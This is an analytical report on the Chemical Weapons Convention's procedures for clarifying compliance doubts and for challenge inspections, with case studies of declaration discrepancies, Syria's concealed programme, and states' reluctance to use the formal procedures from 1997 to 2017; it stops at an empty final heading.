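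The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, offers limited help. Dorn and Scott explain that A could not force B to appear before it unless both had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction. The Council or the Conference could request an advisory opinion without B's consent, but the opinion would not be binding. Trapp adds that the convention's article on settling disputes may not be used to get around its provisions on non-compliance.

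The treaty gives the Council few standards to apply. In 1995, Dorn and Scott thought that the treaty could have included procedures to ensure fair treatment of a suspected state before any decision on compliance. They did not consider the omission serious, since the Council and the Conference could correct it in their rules of procedure. The Council's rules, which the Conference approved in May 1997, cover notice, agendas, seating and voting, but they set no test for whether an answer is sufficient and give the accused state no hearing beyond the ordinary right to attend.

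Trapp's criteria for technical fact-finding could serve as a starting point, though he wrote them for inspections. The findings should bear directly on the legal question, come from generally accepted methods, and be assessed against accepted criteria. B's water figures would do well on all three, since engineers know roughly how much chlorine a given volume of water needs. A statement that B has always respected its obligations would fail all three.

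### What happens if a state does not answer

A state that ignores a clarification request breaks the treaty, because paragraphs 2 and 4 both say that it "shall" answer within ten days. But Article IX attaches no consequence to silence, such as treating the suspicion as confirmed, triggering an inspection or suspending the state's rights. A state with something to hide may therefore decide that silence is safer than a detailed answer that others could check.

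The sequence in paragraph 4 also does not clearly cover silence. A may ask for more if it considers "the clarification" inadequate, so B could claim that this right never arises if B gives no clarification. Few governments would accept that claim, because it would reward the worst behaviour. A does not need to rely on that clause, however. The 60-day rule depends only on whether the doubt has been resolved, so A can go to the Conference after 60 days of silence just as it can after 60 days of bad answers.

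If B does not reply, the Council can request under Article VIII, paragraph 36, that B put matters right by a set date. If B ignores that request too, the Conference can, under Article XII, suspend B's rights, but only after two votes by the Council and one by the Conference. The first Council vote needs 28 members to agree that B's failure to reply is serious enough to act on.

### Whether a state must ask directly first

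Under paragraph 2, states "should, whenever possible, first" talk to each other, but this does not bind a state that wants a challenge inspection. Whether it binds a state that goes straight to the Council is less clear. Paragraph 2 preserves the right to an inspection but does not mention the right to use the Council, so one could infer that a state must talk to the other state before making a Council request. The stronger argument is that "should" expresses a recommendation, because the drafters used "shall" for obligations, as they did two lines later for the duty to reply. Paragraph 4 also gives every State Party the right to use the Council without requiring it to show that it has already asked the other state.

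US regulations are consistent with this reading. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention* provides that states "may attempt" to resolve issues between themselves or through the OPCW, and "may also" request a challenge inspection. The regulations don't bind other countries, but they show that one of the treaty's main drafters regarded the routes as alternatives. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty contains almost the same sentence as Article IX. The Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) shows that this treaty also recommends talks "whenever possible" without prejudice to the right to request an inspection.

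In 2018, Russia insisted that Britain should have sent it a request under paragraph 2 about the Salisbury poisoning. The word "should" in that paragraph gives the complaint some weight. A government that could easily have asked but chose not to has departed from what the treaty recommends, and it can expect others to want a reason. But it keeps its right to go to the Council or to request an inspection.

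## Challenge inspection, the last step

The clarification steps produce letters, reports and meetings, but a state that wants inspectors to visit a site has to request a challenge inspection. Paragraphs 8 to 25 of Article IX set out the right to request one and the main rules. Under paragraph 10 of that article, every State Party must permit the inspection. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the timetable, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces its text. The annexes are as binding as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

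### The request

If State A still does not believe State B's account of the chlorine cylinders in the airfield hangar, it can send a request for a challenge inspection to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must identify B, the point of entry where the inspectors will arrive, the size and type of the site, and A's observer. It must also specify which provisions B may have broken and how, and include "all appropriate information" behind the concern. A therefore has to share something like its satellite photographs, though "appropriate" probably leaves it some room to protect intelligence sources.

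A can withhold the exact location at first, but must provide it in time for the Director-General to tell B at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. A then gives coordinates, to the nearest second if possible (about 30 metres of latitude), and proposes a perimeter. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If it breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw it.

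The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and immediately checks that it contains the required items. If any are missing, the Director-General helps A complete the request before preparations begin. Paragraph 14 gives the Director-General no power to reject a request because the suspicion looks weak. The inspectors' mandate must also conform to the request, so the Secretariat cannot narrow its scope.

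The Director-General chooses the team from inspectors specially designated for this work, and nobody from A or B can be on it. Before filing, A may ask whether the Secretariat can act at once. This is sensible, because a long delay after the request would mainly give B warning.

### The vote that can stop an inspection

The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members vote to do so. The Council has 41 members, so this takes 31 votes. A and B may not vote, but their seats still count towards the 41. If neither is on the Council, 11 members can prevent it from stopping the inspection by not voting against the inspection, and if both are, nine members are enough.

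The 31 votes needed to stop an inspection are hard to reach. If none of the ten Western members voted to stop it, all 31 other members would have to. If B held one of those 31 seats, only 30 votes would be left, because B could not vote.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite rule and allows an on-site inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its own Executive Council approve it. Diplomats call this a "green light" procedure and the chemical one a "red light" procedure. The difference matters most for governments that would rather not take sides, because a government that abstains or has no instructions from its capital helps the accused state under the test-ban treaty but helps the inspection under Article IX. If a challenge inspection needed the chemical weapons Council's ordinary 28 votes to start, any 14 members could prevent it by abstaining.

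B therefore has 12 hours to persuade 31 governments to go on record that the request is improper, which is hard to do when B may be guilty. But the vote also gives an innocent state little protection against harassment. Most of its protection comes later, from its right to shield secrets and from the Council's review.

The Council's 12 hours run from its receipt of the request, but A may name the site later. On a literal reading, the time for a vote could expire before the members knew which airfield A meant. B's supporters would surely argue that the 12 hours start only when the request is complete.

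### From the point of entry to the perimeter

Most of the time limits in Part X run from the team's arrival at the point of entry. Within 24 hours, B must accept A's perimeter or propose another one. B's alternative must include all of A's perimeter, so B can make the inspectors start further out but cannot exclude the hangar. In either case, B must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours, or 24 hours if the site is a declared facility.

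If the two sides still disagree, they have another 72 hours at the site to agree on the perimeter. If they can't, B's version becomes final. The 108-hour limit for access within A's requested perimeter is the sum of the initial 36 hours and these 72.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receipt |
| The Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after it receives the request |
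| The Director-General notifies B, including the location | At least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival |
| B starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team's arrival |
| B accepts the perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
| The team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival (24 for a declared facility) |
| Talks at the site about a disputed perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
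| B gives access within A's perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection itself | At most 84 hours, unless B agrees to extend it |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after it returns to its base |
| B receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection |
| The team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

B can keep inspectors out of the hangar for four and a half days after they land, or five days counting the minimum notice. If both sides use all the time allowed, the inspection ends eight and a half days after B learns of it, not counting briefings.

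Five days is long enough to empty a hangar, so Part X requires monitoring of the exits. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, B must start recording every vehicle that leaves A's perimeter by land, air or water, using logs, photographs or video. B gives the inspectors these records when they reach the perimeter. From then on the inspectors watch the exits themselves and may inspect departing vehicles, though B can limit what they see. They may not inspect people, anything entering the site, or private passenger cars leaving it.

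The exit rules leave B at least a day to move the cylinders unobserved, because it can have 12 hours' notice and then another 12 hours before it has to record anything. For up to 24 hours after that, the only records may be B's own. A truck that left on the first night could still show up on a satellite photograph, and inspectors may take air, soil, effluent and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Sampling is more likely to detect a leaky store of nerve agent than sealed chlorine cylinders, which may leave no trace.

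### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and B negotiate how much the inspectors see. B must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional rules on property and searches. It may protect its national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a violation. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable.

Suppose a new surveillance drone stands beside the chlorine cylinders. B may cover the drone with a sheet, log off its control computers and take papers out of the office. The inspectors can still count the cylinders, ask for the purchase records and look for equipment that could fill shells. If they suspect that more cylinders are under the sheet, B must make every reasonable effort to show that there are none. For instance, it could lift one side of the sheet without exposing the drone's sensors.

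B may also restrict the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the convention's three Schedules and their breakdown products. That keeps inspectors from identifying other materials at a military base or a chemical company. But chlorine is not on any Schedule, so the restricted analysis would miss the chemical A is worried about. B would then have to settle the matter another way, for example with its water-treatment figures.

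For a larger site, B can let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random. If the site has 20 locked stores and B lets inspectors open five, they have a 25% chance of finding chemical shells kept in just one store. If four stores contain shells, the chance of finding at least one of those stores rises to about 72%. Random selection is better at detecting a large stockpile than a small one. B still has to make a reasonable effort to show that the 15 unopened stores are not being used for anything prohibited.

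If B covers half the hangar and explains nothing, the inspectors cannot force their way in. They can only describe what happened in their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation B gave. B would then have to defend its conduct before every other member, although obstruction does not prove a violation.

### The observer

A's observer may come from A or from a third state, which would help if A and B have no diplomatic relations. B should normally accept the observer but can refuse. An accepted observer arrives at the same point of entry as the team, can contact A's embassy throughout and may come to the perimeter. B decides how much of the site the observer sees.

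The observer may make recommendations, which the inspectors follow only as far as they think appropriate. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. A could therefore learn within hours that the cylinders match B's records, without waiting for the preliminary report, and could drop the matter early. A pays the observer's costs in the country.

### The report, the Council's review and the abuse clause

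The preliminary report goes to A, B and the Council. B sees a draft of the final report and can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the Secretariat decides whether to remove it. The main text describes the inspection in general terms, and the Secretariat keeps an appendix with the details about A's concern. Every State Party receives the final report and the assessments that A and B submit.

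The Council reviews whether B complied, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether A abused its right to request an inspection. A and B may take part in the review. If B sits on the Council, it can apparently vote on its own case, as with the group of experts. The Council can also make recommendations to the Conference, which must then consider action under Article XII.

If the Council finds abuse, it considers whether to charge A for costs, which could include flights, laboratory work and the inspectors' time. The convention sets no amount and does not define abuse, but finding nothing is not abuse in itself. A state that acted in good faith on mistaken intelligence should therefore not be charged, though one that requested an inspection to photograph a rival's drone might be. Charging A would presumably take the Council's usual 28 votes, so the penalty is a weak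 deterrent for a state with many friends on the Council.

### When the allegation is use

Part XI of the Verification Annex, which is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Investigations of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, adds special rules for cases in which someone may already have used a chemical weapon, or a riot control agent as a method of warfare. The Part X rules suit a fixed, fenced site, but after an attack the evidence may be in a crater, a hospital ward or a refugee camp across the border.

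The inspectors may therefore visit hospitals, refugee camps and any area the attack could have affected. They may take blood, urine and tissue samples, interview victims, witnesses and medical staff, read medical records, and attend autopsies. If they need to follow evidence into a neighbouring State Party, the Director-General asks that state for access too. The Director-General can also add outside experts to the team.

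The timetable also changes. If the team has not left within 24 hours of the request, the Director-General must explain the delay to the Council and the states concerned. The team sends a situation report within 24 hours of reaching the country. If fighting prevents safe access, the inspection continues until the team can enter and finish, whereas an ordinary challenge inspection needs the host's consent to go beyond 84 hours. The report must describe any impurities or other findings that could help identify the weapon's origin. This rule does not require the team to name the attacker, but the findings could provide much of the evidence for doing so.

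### No requests by 2025, and the state of readiness

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) reports that no State Party had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since the convention entered into force in 1997. Uzumcu (2024), a former Director-General, said that the continuing allegations in Syria should normally have led to a challenge inspection, but no member was willing to request one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the attack on Douma in April 2018, instead of launching air strikes.

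The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors went to Slovakia to practise reconnaissance, sampling and the secure handling of evidence with live chemical agents, in scenarios based on both kinds of inspection. In December 2024, ten people practised setting up the mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic, and 16 attended a workshop on the practical side of both procedures. Eighteen inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation in April 2025, which seems useful because so much of Part X consists of bargaining. But the OPCW listed no full rehearsal for that year in which a government received a team at 12 hours' notice and negotiated over a real perimeter.

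Many governments have also neglected the arrangements that make short-notice inspections possible. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated points of entry, although an inspection request has to name one. Twenty had given no usable information about visas for inspectors. Only 94 had provided standing clearance for unscheduled aircraft or a way to speed it up, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies a team could use. A state that wanted to delay inspectors could do so at the airport, before any of the time limits in Part X began to run.

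More recently, the organisation has run short of money. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that it had used up an €8 million reserve by November 2026, and that the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution for the year by October. The Director-General planned to pause some activities in December, including deployments to Syria. Her announcement did not make clear whether the organisation could still send a team on a challenge inspection, so a state considering one would have good reason to ask her first.

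## How gaps in declarations have been cleared up since 1997

The OPCW routinely questions its members outside the formal steps of Article IX. The Secretariat compares each state's declarations with the Secretariat's records and with other states' declarations. When something is missing or inconsistent, it writes to the state's National Authority, without accusing anyone of breaking the treaty. The National Authority may have to ask a company for the answer.

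### Late and incomplete industry declarations

If a state lists a plant that makes a chemical on one of the Schedules but leaves out the quantity, the Secretariat cannot tell whether the plant makes enough to qualify for inspection, so it asks the state. The convention sets no deadline for the reply and no penalty for failing to reply. By contrast, a state has ten days to answer a request under Article IX. The Secretariat can take an unresolved doubt about compliance to the Council, but 28 governments are unlikely to vote for a formal remedy over one missing quantity.

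The declarations themselves have deadlines. States had until 31 March 2026 to report their industry's activities in 2025, and the OPCW (2026) counted 72 that did so on time, six of which had nothing to declare. A year earlier, 76 had met the deadline. The Council adopted a decision on late declarations in 2007, and the Director-General still reports to the Council about them. In March 2026 the Council "noted" the latest report, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Noting a report does not commit the Council to any action, so late states face mild pressure.

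A late declaration also creates work for others. If an exporting state has not filed, the declaration of an importer that filed on time shows a transfer with no matching export.

### When exporter and importer disagree

Each year, states declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they exported to and imported from every other country. The Secretariat compares the exporter's figures with the importer's. If they differ by more than the convention's declaration threshold for that chemical, the Secretariat records a "transfer discrepancy" and writes to the states involved. The threshold is 1 kilogram for the incapacitating agent BZ, 100 kilograms for the other toxic chemicals on Schedule 2, 1 tonne for Schedule 2 precursors, and 30 tonnes for anything on Schedule 3.

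Discrepancies in declared transfers of scheduled chemicals are normal. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), by the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, gives the OPCW's figures for 2019. States declared 1,603 transfers that year, of which 817 were above the thresholds. Of those 817, 581 (71%) showed discrepancies, which involved 92 States Parties. The Stimson Center found similar rates in earlier years.

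The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives an example involving two Schedule 3 chemicals, methyldiethanolamine and triethanolamine. Industry uses the first to clean natural gas and the second in cosmetics and cement, but both can also be used to make nitrogen mustards, which are blister agents. State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine to State B, and B declares that it imported 20. The 35-tonne gap is above the threshold, so the Secretariat writes to both states. A searches its records and finds that it had entered 20 tonnes of triethanolamine under the wrong name.

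| Chemical | A's exports, as first declared | B's imports | Gap | A's exports, corrected | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine | 55 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 35 tonnes | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Triethanolamine | "Under 30 tonnes" (actually 11) | 32 tonnes | Not counted | 31 tonnes | 1 tonne |

A's explanation is believable because its new total for triethanolamine is within a tonne of what B declared, which would probably not have happened if A had invented the clerical error. Another 15 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine are still unexplained, but the Secretariat no longer treats them as a discrepancy because they are below the 30-tonne threshold. The threshold is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but it also means that a state could lose track of several truckloads without anyone being required to follow up.

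Many discrepancies have similarly mundane causes. Officials declare litres as kilograms or kilograms as tonnes. Some countries use a comma as the decimal mark, so "1,500 tonnes" can mean one and a half tonnes or fifteen hundred. When a shipment leaves in late December and arrives in January, the exporter and importer count it in different years, which creates a discrepancy in both. Customs offices sometimes record a country the cargo passed through as its destination, and governments may not know what enters their free ports.

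Other discrepancies arise even when both states follow the rules. A state need not declare a mixture that contains 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor, but it may choose a stricter limit. In another of the OPCW's examples, state A counts every mixture above 10% and declares exports of 25.8 tonnes, while state B applies the 30% limit and declares imports of 21 tonnes. Neither has to correct anything. Weight limits also cause discrepancies. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) says that Britain applies no minimum threshold to Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, whereas U.S. Government rules from 2003 required companies to report trade in a Schedule 2 chemical only above a threshold. Many small shipments can therefore add up to a large total in one country's declaration and be missing from another's, so a country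 that reports more thoroughly than its trading partners can end up with more discrepancies.

There are also fewer mistakes than discrepancies. If country A declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under one registry number and country B declares the same cargo as 22.6 tonnes of one component and 35.4 tonnes of the other, the Secretariat records three discrepancies, even though the totals agree.

States have tried for years to reduce the number of discrepancies. In 2008 the Conference adopted guidelines for declaring imports and exports. A review conference in 2013 noted that the discrepancies were continuing, and the Secretariat later surveyed members about how they collect trade data (OPCW, *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures*, 2017). The 2022 reply form lists causes for officials to choose from, and the Secretariat treats some of the answers as corrections to the original declaration,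 which saves a second round of paperwork. At a meeting in November 2024, 200 participants from 128 states discussed the role of customs and good practice in resolving discrepancies (OPCW, 2025). Customs officers can also look up the trade codes for scheduled chemicals in an OPCW handbook, whose 2024 edition covers 2,236 chemicals, according to India's National Authority (NACWC, *Handbook on Chemicals*).

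None of these measures removes the differences between national rules, which states are entitled to keep. As long as seven in ten of the larger transfers show a discrepancy, a state that diverted a cargo could expect the resulting discrepancy to look ordinary. It could also select "not identified" on the form to tell the Secretariat that it has checked its figures and found no error. If the other state does the same, the discrepancy remains until the two governments resolve it between themselves. Comparing declarations also cannot detect a trade that both sides conceal, or any trade in unscheduled chemicals such as chlorine.

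### Syria's declaration under Assad

Syria was the hardest test of this kind of questioning. It joined the convention in September 2013, after a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and an American threat of air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW verified the destruction of the chemicals Syria had declared and shipped abroad, and of all 27 declared production facilities.

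Syria's declaration contained gaps and contradictions, and the Secretariat set up the Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to go through them with Syrian officials. Discrepancies between trade figures usually have innocent causes, but these gaps concerned large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that the government might never have declared or whose fate inspectors could not verify. The Secretariat had more authority in Syria than in other countries because an Executive Council decision and a UN Security Council resolution had set special terms in 2013 for eliminating the Syrian programme.

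The team worked in rounds of consultation. During the 27th, in May 2024, it held technical meetings in Damascus, visited three declared sites, took eight samples and interviewed three people, according to an OPCW report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). If the team found something Syria could not explain, the Secretariat could add it to a list of "outstanding issues" and close it once it considered the issue resolved.

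One dispute shows how slowly this went. Between 2020 and 2023 the team took samples at two declared sites, and the laboratories found chemicals that should not have been there. The Secretariat shared the first results with Syria in February 2021. After three rounds of consultations and several diplomatic notes, it still had no explanation it thought scientifically plausible. On 11 June 2024 it asked again and warned that a weak answer might lead it to open further issues. It gave Syria ten days to reply, and Syria did so on the tenth.

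Article IX also sets a ten-day limit, but the Secretariat had chosen this one itself, and its warning put little pressure on a government that already had 19 open issues. Syria ignored another request altogether. In July 2021 it reported that an attack had destroyed two chlorine cylinders connected with the 2018 attack on Douma. Inspectors had last seen them at a storage site 60 kilometres from where they were reportedly destroyed. Within a week, the Secretariat asked for all relevant information about the move, but almost three years later it had received no response.

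In 2016 the Council asked the Director-General to meet senior Syrian officials while the team continued its technical work, according to an OPCW report. In July 2020 it went further and gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and resolve every outstanding issue. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its voting rights and its eligibility for office.

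The Council acted in 2020 mainly because of the finding that the Syrian air force had carried out those three attacks. Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, explains the reasoning in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Syria had used the weapons after supposedly giving them all up, so its declaration could not have been complete. The Declaration Assessment Team had reported the same conclusion for years, based on chemistry and paperwork, without comparable effect.

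By the end of 2024, ten years of work had resolved seven of the 26 issues with Syria's declaration. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, recorded three rounds of consultations that year and 19 issues still open. This was poor progress, but the questioning also kept the case open. Without it, governments could easily have treated the destruction of the declared stock as the end of the Syrian programme. The Secretariat consistently refused to describe the declaration as accurate and complete, and later discoveries proved it right.

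### What came to light after December 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities inherited Syria's obligations under the convention, and in February 2025 they told the visiting Director-General that they accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including the mandate to identify who carried out chemical attacks. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites the following month. In June 2025 the Secretariat moved the Declaration Assessment Team's work to a new Office of Special Missions.

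Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the Secretariat now had information about more than 100 others, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. Samples from decaying, buried barrels at one site contained two chemical warfare agents. During a deployment that began that month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

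According to the OPCW's progress report for April 2026, inspectors had received more than 50,000 pages by that month, and staff had to register and analyse each document. They also interviewed former weapons experts several times. On 15 June 2026 Syria's government amended the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions that Assad's government had concealed.

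Twenty-seven rounds of consultations had not produced these disclosures. A challenge inspection might have found some of the weapons, since it is hard to remove bombs from a store unnoticed. But the requesting state would have needed to know where to send the inspectors, who would normally have had only 84 hours there. Items can also disappear when the host cooperates. In early 2026 the new authorities had to investigate the loss of 75 undeclared cylinders from a location in the Aleppo area that the Secretariat already knew about. A challenge inspection also gives no general right to search a country's archives or interview its scientists over several years. Much of what inspectors learned after 2024 therefore depended on a government that wanted them to know. The stronger case for a challenge inspection under Assad is that it would have forced him either to open a specific undeclared site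 or to obstruct the inspectors in front of every other member.

The number of open issues hardly reflects these developments. It was 19 at the end of 2024, just after Assad's officials had gone, and still 19 on 29 June 2026, two weeks after the amended declaration. The Secretariat needs to find the relevant evidence in the documents before it can close an issue, so receiving a lot of new information does not quickly shorten the list. A government that admits more may even raise new questions.

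That posed a problem for Syria's voting rights. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain them only once it had done everything the Council demanded in 2020, including resolving all the outstanding issues. In November 2025 the Conference instead let the Council decide on restoring them, "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The exception was reasonable, because holding the new government to the old condition would have punished it for its predecessor's secrecy. But it meant that Syria recovered its rights while most of the questions about its declaration were unanswered.

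The Council restored those rights on 9 July 2026, on a proposal by Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. The same day it approved a plan for verifying the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah, 37 kilometres north of Damascus (Newsday), and agreements on monitoring storage sites there and in Homs. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014, according to the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. In early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported, so Syria may have to amend its declaration again.

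## Why states kept most concerns out of the formal procedure, 1997–2017

While the Secretariat wrote to states about gaps in their declarations, governments raised their own doubts with one another, mostly in private. In 2003 the members held their First Review Conference to assess how the convention was working. In its report, the conference noted that members had used bilateral consultations, which it called valuable. It also noted that the Council had received no clarification requests since 1997 and that no state had requested a challenge inspection.

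### Talks, visits and public accusations

The fullest public record of the private talks comes from the United States. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the President to report every year on other members' compliance and to explain what the government had done about each country it could not certify as compliant. The resolution listed three steps: initiating a challenge inspection, publicizing the conduct, and seeking an urgent meeting at the highest diplomatic level. The senators apparently regarded an inspection as a normal response to serious doubts about compliance.

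American officials mostly addressed their concerns through talks. The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2011) covers six of the 188 members at the time. It describes discussions with all six, but no request to the Council and no challenge inspection.

The talks with China, which began in 1998 and dealt with its former weapons programme, went fairly well. By 2011 American officials had concluded that China had declared its past production accurately, but they did not expect an answer on whether it had once transferred chemical agents to another country. They also had a new question about a spill of nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, at a pharmaceutical factory that China had not declared.

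American and Iranian officials talked in the margins of Council meetings in 2001 and 2004, but the two conversations did not fully resolve any of the American concerns. Between the two, the United States accused Iran publicly. Rademaker (2003), the Assistant Secretary of State for Arms Control, told the other members in *National Statement to the First Review Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States believed Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. Iran's delegate rejected the charge the same day, according to Kelle (2003) in *The CWC After Its First Review Conference*. The delegate said that Iran had built up its chemical weapons capability in response to Iraqi attacks in the 1980s, and had since declared it and destroyed it under OPCW verification.

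By 2011 the State Department no longer asserted that Iran had a stockpile, only that it could not certify that Iran had none, because of irregularities in Iran's declaration and "insufficient clarification". It still could not certify this in 2017, 16 years after the first conversation (U.S. Department of State, 2017).

American officials thought that Russia had left some chemical agents and weapons out of its declaration. The two countries discussed the declaration's accuracy in 2002, 2003 and 2006. The United States proposed further expert talks in 2006 and again in 2010, but by July 2010 Russia had not agreed to them. A request through the Council would at least have given Russia a deadline to respond.

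Other states reported problems themselves. In 2010 Denmark discovered that a pharmaceutical company on its territory had made more nitrogen mustard than the 10 kilograms a year the convention allows, as an intermediate in a painkiller for children with cancer. The reactor was also too large, and the plant might therefore have technically counted as a chemical weapons factory. Denmark told the Secretariat, ordered the company to stop, and brought two of its technical experts to The Hague, where any delegation could question them at an open meeting. The United States and several other states also held separate talks with the Danes. Denmark then asked the Council to consider changing either the definition or the limit. The U.S. State Department judged that Denmark had acted responsibly, although the legal question was still open in 2011. In September 2011, Albanian officials told the American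 embassy in Tirana that they had found a small quantity of toxic chemicals, according to a later State Department report.

Visits by consent could reveal much more than talks. In March 2003 Libya approached Britain and the United States about giving up its weapons programmes. American and British experts visited in October and December for three weeks of meetings. The Libyans showed them hidden facilities, sulfur mustard, bombs designed to carry it, and stored equipment that could have been used in a second factory. Libya did not join the convention until February 2004. Article IX applies only between members, so it played no part in the visits, which depended on Libya's decision to cooperate.

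The Libyan case also shows how little outsiders could learn from public statements. In his speech a month after Libya's approach, Rademaker said that Libya appeared to be working towards a chemical weapons capability and urged it to join the convention. He gave no hint that the governments were in contact.

### Why the count is a lower bound

Rademaker told the same conference that the United States had used "the consultative provisions of Article IX on numerous occasions", often with great success. The 2011 report calls such talks "compliance discussions" and never cites Article IX. Neither source specifies whether the United States consulted informally under paragraph 1 or made bilateral requests under paragraph 2, which, unlike informal consultations, carry a deadline. The United States might have made formal requests that neither government published.

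In November 2003 a senior American official, DeSutter, briefed the Director-General on "bilateral compliance consultations with several countries", according to a leaked cable (WikiLeaks, 2003). The cable's paragraph on the briefing was marked confidential, which suggests how such talks stayed out of public view. The surviving account does not establish which countries she meant.

Any count of bilateral requests is therefore a lower bound, and even the OPCW could not compile a complete list, because states need not send the Council a copy. The figures for Council requests and challenge inspections are more reliable, because a state cannot make either without involving the organisation. The main question is why governments that were willing to question other states, and sometimes to accuse them, did not take those two steps.

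### Exposing what a government knows

Governments rarely explain in public why they have not asked for an inspection. The nearest substitute is *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), which summarises a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries, including serving officials, worked through an invented case.

In that case, the American suspicion rested on a doctor's conversation with a plant worker, an intercepted telephone call between two managers, and infrared images of unusual activity at night. Submitting the call as evidence would have revealed to the managers that someone was listening. The participants thought governments would be unlikely to release such material. The Council's 41 members normally pass what they hear to their capitals, so a secret shared with them is likely to leak.

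Exposing intelligence sources was a real concern, at least for Washington. According to the U.S. Department of State (2023), its compliance reports rely on evidence from the intelligence agencies and on contacts with other countries. But the convention sets no standard of evidence for requesting an inspection, and the participants thought that a request could rest on far less than conclusive evidence and leave out its sources. The requesting state's observer could then give the inspectors more detail in confidence.

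A clarification request puts sources at less risk than an inspection request, because the state does not have to submit any evidence with it. The workshop participants still worried, as the negotiators had, that the question itself would warn a violator. But the United States ran the same risk each time it raised a doubt privately with China, Iran or Russia. The need to protect sources helps explain why no state requested an inspection, but it explains why states preferred private talks to Council requests only if they feared a leak to third countries more than a warning to the suspect.

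### An inspection that finds nothing

A government that requests an inspection also has to consider that the inspectors may find nothing. Inspectors have 84 hours, and the host can still restrict what they see. The workshop participants thought that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of any building that contained filled chemical munitions, because obstruction would do it less political damage than being caught. Inspectors could realistically expect, at most, indirect evidence, such as records that did not match the plant's stated purpose. Other governments might still take an inconclusive report as clearing the accused state.

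American officials clearly had this problem in mind. Rademaker warned the review conference that "the absence of evidence is not necessarily evidence of absence", and compared Weimar Germany's evasions with Iraq's. He was speaking about arms inspections in general, but a government that expects inspectors to miss things has little reason to risk its credibility on a single inspection.

Another explanation, less flattering to Washington, is that an inspection in Iran might have found nothing because there was nothing to find. When Rademaker spoke, American troops in Iraq were conducting what Boyd's *Albania Has Chemical Arms; CWC Review Conference Meets* called a "so-far fruitless search" for chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's more cautious wording in 2011 fits this possibility, though it could also reflect a change in drafting policy. Either way, a public accusation was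 safer for the accuser than an inspection, since nobody could check it.

The workshop recommended that the requesting state lower expectations before an inspection by presenting it as a way to clarify a concern and explaining that a failure to find proof would not establish that the other state was complying. That is sensible, but the position would be hard to maintain after a first inspection that the world's press had followed.

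### Retaliation and the charge of abuse

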